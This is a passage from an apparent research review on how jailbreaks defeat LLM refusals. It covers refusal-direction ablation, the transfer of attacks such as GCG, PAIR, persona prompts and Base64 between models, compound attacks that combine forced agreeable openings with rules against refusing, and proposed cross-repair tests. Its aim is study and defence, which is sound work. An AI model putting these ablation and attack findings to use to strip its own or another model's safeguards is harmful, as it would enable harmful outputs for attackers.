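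The automated judge often mistook refusals for compliance. It put average vulnerability at 52.8%, while human labels suggest about 27.8%. Chang and colleagues therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models themselves. Under their labels, the correlation was still higher for same-run pairs, by 0.156 (95% confidence interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 under the judge's labels for the same answers. The general finding seems sound, but the size of the difference is less certain. Because every model received the same fixed prompts, the study also can't show how much attacks tuned to each model, such as GCG and PAIR, would vary.

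### How much does the refusal direction explain?

Models from two training runs might have different weaknesses because they refuse in different ways, or because the same kind of refusal signal responds differently to particular prompts. Chang and colleagues studied this in 12 models from three training runs that used the same data recipe.

Removing each model's own refusal direction raised the share of plain harmful requests it did not refuse from 22–30% to 80–98%. Removing a random direction from three of the models changed that share by at most 2.5 percentage points. All three runs therefore produced models whose refusals depend heavily on one direction.

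The best layer and token position for finding that direction varied. When Chang and colleagues used the same ones for every model, removing the direction raised non-refusal to at least 90% in two runs but only to 43–51% in the third. Someone who tested only there could have wrongly concluded that the model in the third run refuses by a different mechanism.

#### Using another run's direction

The refusal directions of models from different runs were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of −0.021, compared with 0.947 within a run. Removing one run's direction from another run's model had almost no effect. These results are weak evidence that the mechanisms differ, because two networks can do the same computation while arranging their internal dimensions differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) similarly reports that attacks on a model's internal representations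 jailbroke that model but did not transfer to others.

To allow for this, Chang and colleagues looked for the rotation that best matched one model's activations to another's on 512 separate instructions:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R = I}\lVert XR - Y\rVert^2$$

*X* and *Y* contain the two models' activations for the same tokens. They rotated the first model's refusal direction with *R*, removed the result from the second model, and compared the effect with that of removing the second model's own direction:

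$$T = \frac{v_{\text{rotated}} - v_{\text{before}}}{v_{\text{own}} - v_{\text{before}}}$$

*v* is the share of plain harmful requests that the model does not refuse. A value of 1 means the borrowed direction worked as well as the model's own. The average was 0.903, and 11 of the 12 models met the criterion Chang and colleagues set in advance. Rotations fitted to mismatched prompts averaged only 0.043.

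The borrowed directions clearly carry information about refusal, but they may not be equivalent to the models' own. About half of the matched tokens belonged to the chat template, and in one run the close alignment between directions largely disappeared when those tokens were excluded. Better alignment also did not reliably produce a larger effect. Some rotated directions had a similarity of only about 0.5 to any candidate direction in the receiving model but worked roughly as well as that model's own direction, while others with similarities above 0.9 had 59% to 79% of the effect.

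#### Copying one number per prompt

A second intervention tested whether the refusal direction explains which jailbreaks succeed. For each prompt, Chang and colleagues measured how far a model's projection was above or below its own average, in standard deviations. They then edited model *M* to match model *O*, from another run, by adding

$$\sigma_M\,(z_O - z_M)\,\hat r_M$$

to its activations. Here *z* is the standardised projection for that prompt, *σ_M* is the standard deviation of *M*'s projections, and *r̂_M* is *M*'s own refusal direction. If *M* is 0.5 standard deviations above its average on a prompt and *O* is 1 below, the edit lowers *M*'s projection by 1.5 standard deviations. They made the edit at layer 13 of 16, at the last prompt token and throughout the answer.

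If the refusal direction fully explained the difference between the runs, the edited model *M′* should resemble *O* as closely as two models from the same run resemble each other. Chang and colleagues measured how much of that distance the edit covered:

$$\text{closure} = \frac{r(M',O)-r(M,O)}{r(M,M_{\text{same run}})-r(M,O)}$$

If the edit raises the correlation from 0.82 to 0.90 and same-run models correlate at 0.984, closure is 0.08 / 0.164, or about 0.49. Measured closure averaged 0.492 across 12 combinations of models and ranged from 0.395 to 0.622. The table shows the controls for the first three combinations.

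| Edit | Average closure |
|---|---|
| Projections from a model of another run | 0.483 |
| Projections from a second model of that other run | 0.498 |
| The other model's projections, assigned to the wrong prompts | −1.229 |
| Projections at an earlier layer and different token | 0.029 |
| No change | −0.020 |

One number per prompt therefore accounts for about half of the gap in correlation, which is not the same as half of the variance. In an observational analysis of 72 pairs in the other 24 data recipes, differences in projection correlated with differences in vulnerability at −0.575 after correction for noise. Squaring this gives an estimate of about 33% of the variance.

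The rest could come from other directions, other layers or a poor estimate of the refusal direction. Even for the half that the edit explains, we don't know why a prompt produces a stronger refusal signal in one run than in another. The result supports a shared late stage, but the causes before it could differ, and one could be a failure to detect the harm.

#### A harmfulness direction that tracks the last token

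Chang and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request. In 71 of the 75 pretraining runs, which token came last explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the projection onto this direction. This may be because 84% of the harmful instructions used to compute the direction ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. In the other four runs, the last token explained only 3% to 5% of the variance, and it is unknown what the direction measured.

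So the same procedure can measure different things in models trained on the same data. This is a reason to be cautious about the other harmfulness readings taken at that position, although Zhao and colleagues' interventions on judgements of harm show that their direction captured more than the final token.

### Which attacks transfer between models?

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied whether jailbreaks transfer more reliably between models that represent ordinary text similarly. They used 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

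To measure similarity, they recorded each model's activations for 10,000 harmless instructions at the last prompt token, about 80% of the way through the layers. For every instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations. They then compared the two models' sets of neighbour links, *G_A* and *G_B*:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

If two models share 60 of the 100 neighbours for every instruction, their similarity is 60 / 140, or about 0.43. Rotating a model's activations does not change which instructions are neighbours, so this measure avoids the problem that made refusal directions from different runs look unrelated.

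Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and scored ten answers to each prompt. They used AUROC to measure how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted its success on another, where success meant that at least one of the ten answers scored 0.5 or higher. By this measure, jailbreaks always transferred strongly between highly similar models, while transfer between less similar models was mixed. Similarity and transfer were more closely related when both models had at least 14 billion parameters.

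These findings are compatible with the differences between training runs. A method that almost always fails and another that almost always works will raise AUROC, even if the two models disagree about many individual prompts. Similar models may also come from the same developer and share safety training, which could explain part of the relationship.

Angell and colleagues tested whether making models more similar helps jailbreaks transfer between them. They fine-tuned three models on another model's answers to harmless instructions and on their own refusals of harmful requests. In one case, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the fine-tuned model then transferred better to the model it imitated. This is good evidence that imitation increases transfer, but the fine-tuning may also have changed which jailbreaks counted as strong. Training the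 same models to imitate an unrelated model would help show whether similarity to the target was responsible.

The later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that persona attacks transfer far more often than ciphers. It suggests that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models. Alternatively, ciphers may fail to transfer because some models can't decode them, which wouldn't show that refusal works differently in those models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* notes that nonsensical suffixes often work on models they weren't optimised for, so unnatural text doesn't always prevent transfer.

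Whether an attack transfers between models is also limited evidence about how it works inside them. A persona prompt could jailbreak two models through different internal mechanisms, and an attack that succeeds on only one could still exploit a weakness that both share.

### Comparing attack families across models

To attribute a signature to an attack family, researchers need to separate the family's usual effect from its effect in one particular model. Suppose *s_fm* is a measurement, such as a refusal projection, for family *f* in model *m*:

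$$s_{fm} = \mu + a_f + b_m + c_{fm} + \varepsilon_{fm}$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a_f* is the family's effect across models, *b_m* is the model's effect across families, *c_fm* is the effect specific to that combination of family and model, and *ε_fm* is measurement noise. A family has a general signature if *a_f* is large compared with the variation in *c_fm*. A study of only one model cannot separate *a_f* from *c_fm*.

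He and colleagues report refusal-head scores for seven attacks on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. Differences between attacks account for about 86% of the variance in these 14 scores. Another 13% comes from attacks that behave differently in the two models, mostly GPTFuzz, which weakened the head much more in Llama-2. The remaining 1% is the overall difference between the models, which is small partly because He and colleagues scaled the scores within each model. This is evidence that some signatures recur across models, but it covers only two models from the same developer, and the pattern was different in Vicuna 7B.

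Ideally, a study would include models from several developers and several pretraining runs of at least one model. Repeating only the post-training is a poor substitute, because models from the same pretraining run have nearly identical weaknesses. New pretraining runs take a lot of compute, about 745 H200 GPU-hours for each of Chang and colleagues' one-billion-parameter reruns, but researchers could use the runs DataDecide has released. If GCG and role-play differed more from each other than either did between runs, that would be much better evidence of family signatures than another comparison on a single Llama model.

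Neither Chang et al. nor Angell et al. tested models above 70 billion parameters or reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The largest models in the study of identical training had only one billion parameters. Reasoning models may need different measurements because the assistant-start position comes before the reasoning, and whether the model refuses could be determined at any point during the reasoning.

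## When do two signatures count as two mechanisms?

Two attack families can leave different signatures and still work in the same way, so the number of mechanisms depends on which differences a researcher counts. The four obvious candidates are separate regions of activation space, sites of action (layers or token positions), components such as attention heads, and repairs, meaning edits that restore refusal for one family but not for another. Existing results give a different number of mechanisms under each criterion.

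| What counts as a difference | Result | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Region of activation space | DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack on the harmfulness and refusal axes | 3 |
| Site of action | Prefills act after the assistant-start position, suffixes and role-play at it | 2 |
| Component | Two attention heads under seven attacks | 4 on Llama-2 7B, 3 on Llama-3 8B |
| Repair | Subtracting one type's jailbreak vector from other types of attack | 1, with a few exceptions |

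The component row uses He and colleagues' scores and treats a head as active if it reaches half of its normal level. A slightly lower cut-off would change the count, since CodeChameleon leaves Llama-2's refusal head at 0.48.

The rows cover different attacks and models, which explains some of the disagreement. But two criteria can also disagree about the same prompts. Ball and colleagues found that each type of jailbreak had a separate cluster of activations, which suggests about a dozen mechanisms. But they also found that a vector from almost any one type stopped nearly all the others, which suggests that the types share a single mechanism.

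A mechanism is a chain of causes, so an intervention that restores refusal is better evidence about mechanisms than a cluster of activations. But such an intervention can also make attacks look more alike than they are.

### The shared last step

Every successful attack must leave the model with a low tendency to refuse. An edit late in the network that raises this tendency will therefore restore refusal, regardless of what lowered it. Similarly, connecting a lamp's bulb to a battery will light it whether the fuse has blown or the switch is broken.

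Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is

$$r = g \times h$$

Here *h* is how strongly the model registers harm, *g* is how much of that signal it passes on, and the model refuses if *r* is at least 0.5. In this invented example, a cipher attack stops the model from registering harm, while a persona attack stops it from passing the signal on.

| Invented input | *h* | *g* | *r* | *r* after restoring *h* | *r* after restoring *g* | *r* after adding 0.9 to it |
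|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Cipher attack | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Persona attack | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Restoring *h* or *g* affects the two attacks differently, but adding 0.9 to *r* stops both. A researcher who tried only the edit to *r* might conclude that the attacks share a mechanism.

This makes it hard to draw conclusions about mechanisms from a defence that works against many families. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) reports that a learned method of steering activations consistently protected against GCG, PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and few-shot attacks, without training on examples of any of them. The method aims to leave the activations of harmless requests almost unchanged, so it is more selective than a general push towards refusal. But we would expect this result whether the six attacks have a common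 cause or only a common outcome.

The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants to block attacks, if a late edit is reliable. It matters more to someone who wants to detect attacks early or fix the training that left the model vulnerable, because both require addressing the causes.

### A cross-repair table

A better test would check whether a repair derived from one family also works on the others. For each family, the researcher would measure how successful attacks change the activations at some site, compared with plain requests that the model refuses. They would then reverse that change in new attacks from every family and record how many the model refuses.

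The invented results below show three possible patterns. Each figure is the percentage of previously successful attacks that the model refuses after the repair.

| Pattern | Repair taken from | Persona attacks | Suffix attacks | Cipher attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Persona | 95 | 92 | 90 |
| | Suffix | 91 | 96 | 89 |
| | Cipher | 90 | 88 | 94 |
| Block-shaped | Persona | 95 | 90 | 8 |
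| | Suffix | 88 | 96 | 6 |
| | Cipher | 7 | 9 | 94 |
| One-sided | Persona | 95 | 91 | 89 |
| | Suffix | 11 | 96 | 87 |
| | Cipher | 8 | 12 | 94 |

In the uniform pattern, every repair works on every family. The families may share a mechanism, or the repairs may all act on a last step that the families share. Repeating the test at earlier layers would help distinguish these explanations. If the pattern stayed uniform at the earliest layer where any repair worked, a shared mechanism would be much more plausible.

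The block-shaped pattern suggests two mechanisms, one for persona and suffix attacks and one for ciphers. A shared last step can't explain this pattern, because a repair that acted there would have worked on all three. But the cipher repair might fail on other attacks because it mostly reverses the effect of strange-looking text. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing harmful and harmless requests in the same format, as Chowdhury and colleagues did for role-play.

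The number of mechanisms is unclear in the one-sided pattern, where the persona repair works on all three families but the cipher repair works only on ciphers. This could happen if ciphers cause an early failure and persona attacks cause a later one, since a repair at the later point also corrects for the earlier failure. It could also happen if persona prompts have several effects, each sufficient to prevent refusal. Reversing all of them would then stop the simpler attacks too, whereas a repair from a simpler attack would leave the persona prompt's other effects in place. Applying every repair at the same site would help distinguish these explanations.

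The choice of site can change the pattern even when the attacks stay the same. In the example with *h* and *g*, repairing each attack where it fails produces separate blocks, while repairing both through *r* produces a uniform table. Repairing the persona attack through *r* and the cipher through *h* produces a one-sided table.

The test also needs controls, because almost any large edit stops some attacks. One way to allow for this is to compare each repair with a random edit of the same size:

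$$T_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij} - M_{0j}}{M_{jj} - M_{0j}}$$

Here *M_ij* is the share of attacks from family *j* that the model refuses after a repair from family *i*, and *M_0j* is the share it refuses after the random edit. A value of 1 means family *i*'s repair works as well on family *j* as *j*'s own. If random edits restore refusal in 10% of cases, the persona repair in the block-shaped pattern scores (90 − 10) / (96 − 10), or 0.93, on suffixes and about −0.02 on ciphers. Researchers would also have to apply the repairs to harmless requests in the same formats, because a repair that makes the model refuse everything always gives a uniform table.

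#### The closest existing experiments

Ball and colleagues' transfer experiment comes closest to a full cross-repair table. Its results are nearly uniform, with hints that some transfer is one-sided. On Vicuna 13B, the GCG vector stopped even the Wikipedia attacks, but the Wikipedia vector let some other attacks through.

The experiment changed activations at every token of the prompt and the answer, so it is vulnerable to the problem of the shared last step. On Qwen, vectors from an early layer hardly worked. The attacks may have no common early cause, or the relevant information may not yet have formed at that layer.

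Xie and colleagues' defence comes closest to a block-shaped result, since prefills and CodeAttack each responded mainly to a different part of the training. This suggests two mechanisms, but training changes far more of the model than a targeted repair does.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) applies a similar test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes images as well as text. Directions estimated from two datasets of jailbreaks also worked as a defence on other datasets. In a second test, each direction came from 50 jailbreak and 50 refusal samples in one category and substantially reduced attack success in the other four. But transfer between datasets or categories does not show that a repair would transfer between attack methods.

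Researchers could fill in other parts of the table by testing the role-play repairs, and the changes LOCA finds for single prompts, on other jailbreak families.

### Does refusal have more than one direction?

Most studies of jailbreaks measure a single refusal direction, so they could miss an attack that suppresses a different one, as PAIR might.

#### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models. They searched with an optimisation procedure instead of subtracting averages. Removing a direction had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests.

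They then extended the search to whole regions in which every direction has these effects:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\}\setminus\{0\}$$

The region between the perpendicular vectors *b₁* to *b_N* is called a concept cone. In two dimensions, it contains every direction between the two vectors. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions in a cone became less effective, especially in smaller models.

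Even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, so it makes more sense to count dimensions than directions. But the dimensions need not be separate mechanisms either. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed either the ordinary refusal direction or a direction perpendicular to it, the other weakened in later layers.

#### Representational independence

To find directions that do not affect each other, Wollschläger and colleagues introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions *λ* and *μ* meet it if, at every layer *l* they examine,

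$$\cos(x^{(l)},\lambda)=\cos(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\mu},\lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)},\mu)=\cos(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\lambda},\mu)$$

Here *x* is the normal activation, and *x̃_μ* is the activation when *μ* is removed throughout the network. The condition is that removing one direction must not change how strongly the other is present. The search penalised departures from this condition, so the directions it found are only approximately independent.

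It found several such directions, and removing any one of them jailbroke models much more often than removing a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects added up, and removing four or more independent directions together was more effective at jailbreaking the model than removing the ordinary refusal direction. Combining ordinary refusal directions from different layers did not help.

A prompt can also suppress one of these directions. Wollschläger and colleagues trained GCG suffixes with the added goal of reducing it, and these suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. This shows that an attack could work through such a direction, but not that ordinary GCG attacks do.

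Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. They have good evidence that several directions can control it, but weaker evidence that these directions belong to separate mechanisms. They optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the ordinary refusal direction. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Two independent directions could also feed into the same later step, in which case their effects would add together, as they did in Gemma.

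#### Different directions, similar refusals

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed directions for eleven categories of refusal in Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B. Some categories concerned harm, such as hate speech or help with crime. Others involved requests that were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or addressed to it as if it were human.

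The directions differed considerably. Those for hate speech and help with crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92, but those for incomplete requests and wrongly refused harmless requests had a similarity of −0.06. Directions from separate samples of the same category usually had similarities above 0.95, so chance can't explain the differences.

Joad and colleagues then steered the models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Without steering, the models refused half of each group. With strong steering along any of the eleven directions, Gemma refused 98% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 88% to 100% of the harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. The direction for humanising requests produced statements that the model is not a person, the one for incomplete requests produced expressions of confusion, and those for harmful requests produced moral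 judgements or disclaimers.

However, directions have little room to differ when nearly every answer is a refusal. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and found broadly similar trade-offs between correct and needless refusals, but several of the directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually.

Removing the directions revealed larger differences between them than adding them did. Removing a safety direction, or the direction for wrongly refused harmless requests, cut Gemma's refusal rate on the harmful prompts from 50% to between 0% and 15%. Removing any of the other four cut it only to between 34% and 45%. Llama still refused 35% to 64% of the harmful prompts whichever direction was removed, possibly because it has redundant routes to refusal. Adding a direction may therefore reveal what different refusals have in common, while removing one is a better test of what a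 particular refusal depends on.

Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders on Gemma to list, for each of the eleven categories, the 1,000 features that best separated refused from answered prompts. At layer 20, 517 features appeared on every list. This large shared core helps explain why steering has similar effects, but each category also has features that others lack.

#### Why directions are not jailbreak mechanisms

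None of these counts gives the number of jailbreak mechanisms. The eleven categories in Joad and colleagues' study are kinds of request, not kinds of attack. A model with one refusal direction could still be jailbroken through several mechanisms, such as a failure to register harm or a failure to pass the signal on. Conversely, a single attack could suppress every dimension of a five-dimensional cone.

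The number of dimensions may also depend on how developers wrote the refusals in the training data. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in OLMo-2 1B using stable rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively occupies. For the first words of the refusals used in training, the stable rank is

$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where *f_k* is the share of refusals that begin with token *k*. If every refusal opens with the same token, the stable rank is 1. If four openings are equally common, it is 4.

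This formula describes only the training targets, but Labunets found that more varied openings were also associated with a higher stable rank in the model's activations and made refusal harder to remove with a single direction. A developer might therefore increase the number of dimensions of refusal just by varying its wording. The evidence comes from one small model, but it is another reason not to treat those dimensions as separate mechanisms.

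### One, two, three or one for each attack?

Researchers have proposed or implied anything from a single mechanism for all jailbreaks to a separate one for each attack. The count of two comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which argued that safety training fails in two main ways.

| Count | What it counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One | A shared loss of refusal | It may be only the last step |
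| Two | Ways in which safety training fails | They are not internal changes |
| Three | Regions on the harmfulness and refusal axes | The results for PAIR conflict between models |
| One for each attack | Clusters of activations, or probes that fail to transfer | Differences in wording and format can produce both |

#### Wei and colleagues' two failure modes

The first failure mode, competing objectives, occurs when a prompt makes the goal of refusing harmful requests conflict with the goals of following instructions and continuing text plausibly. For example, an attacker may tell the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase or forbid it from using the usual words of refusal. The second, mismatched generalisation, occurs when a model can understand a kind of input that its safety training did not cover, such as an encoded request.

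Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on 32 harmful requests. Asking GPT-4 for an agreeable opening worked 22% of the time, but 6% when they replaced the opening with a neutral greeting. Rules against refusing worked 25% of the time, but never when they reversed the rules. This is good evidence that the content of the instructions matters, as the competing objectives explanation would predict.

The test of mismatched generalisation compared GPT-4 with the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. Requests in Base64, a common text encoding, worked 34% of the time on GPT-4 but only 3% of the time on GPT-3.5, mostly because GPT-3.5 failed to understand them. A more capable model can therefore be more vulnerable to an encoding.

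Both failure modes concern training and data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm them only indirectly because they had no access to the models' internals. A single failure mode could involve several mechanisms. For example, an encoded request and a request for an article in the style of a particular website are both cases of mismatched generalisation, but only the encoding hides the words of the request.

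One attack can also use both failure modes. Combining an agreeable opening, rules against refusing and Base64 worked on GPT-4 56% of the time, more often than any of the three alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses compound attacks to test mismatched generalisation, on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually may succeed together. But if a compound attack also made objectives compete, its success would be weak evidence that mismatched generalisation alone was the cause.

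Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play, but other attacks still worked up to 84% of the time. The model also refused a harmless request in the same role-play prompts, so it may have learned to refuse the format. In that case, the difference in success rates would not show whether role-play and the other attacks originally worked through separate mechanisms.

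#### Do two failure modes become three regions?

The failure modes correspond loosely to two of the three regions that Chua and colleagues found. If objectives compete, the model should register the harm but fail to refuse, as it does for DAN. If safety training does not cover the input, the model may register neither harm nor a reason to refuse, as with CodeAttack. PAIR fits neither failure mode, so whether to count two mechanisms or three depends largely on the PAIR result, which is uncertain even within that study.

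The correspondence with CodeAttack is also uncertain, because ciphers and other disguised requests kept a high harmfulness signal in *AdaSteer*. A model could recognise the harm in an unusual input and still fail to refuse it because its training never connected that recognition to refusal, so mismatched generalisation does not predict where in the model the failure will occur.

Ball and colleagues found that their vectors transferred between attacks from Wei and colleagues' two categories. On Vicuna 13B, for example, a vector from prompts that forbid refusals stopped an attack that splits the request into pieces. This counts against the view that the two categories need separate repairs. But Ball and colleagues left Base64 and a letter-substitution cipher out of the experiment, and these are among the clearest cases of mismatched generalisation and perhaps the most likely to need a separate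 repair.

### Why prompt taxonomies cannot settle the number

Taxonomies that sort attacks by "mechanism" describe prompts rather than a model's internals, so the number of categories may not match the number of mechanisms inside the model. Maple and colleagues, for example, assign each attack to exactly one type, according to its dominant mechanism. This rule makes it easier to check how many kinds of attack a benchmark covers, but it produces separate categories whether or not the attacks use separate mechanisms inside a model.

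Giarrusso and colleagues based their seven families on earlier literature and on 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked an Italian language model. They labelled the conversations by hand. The name of one family, "Cognitive Overload & Attention Misalignment", reflects a hypothesis about what such prompts do to the model.

The same attack can also belong to different categories in different schemes. Wei and colleagues treat splitting a sensitive request into pieces as a form of obfuscation, and therefore as mismatched generalisation. Giarrusso and colleagues place a broader version of it under cognitive overload. Both descriptions fit the prompt, so reading it can't show which is right. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* aims to refine Wei and colleagues' account, but it too explains attacks by what training covered rather than by measured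 internal changes.

Taxonomies are still useful for choosing attacks for a cross-repair test. Giarrusso and colleagues' labels have an advantage because they record combinations of techniques. A repair based on prompts that mix persuasion with role-play might reverse the effects of both, and would then appear to transfer to each family even if the two work differently.
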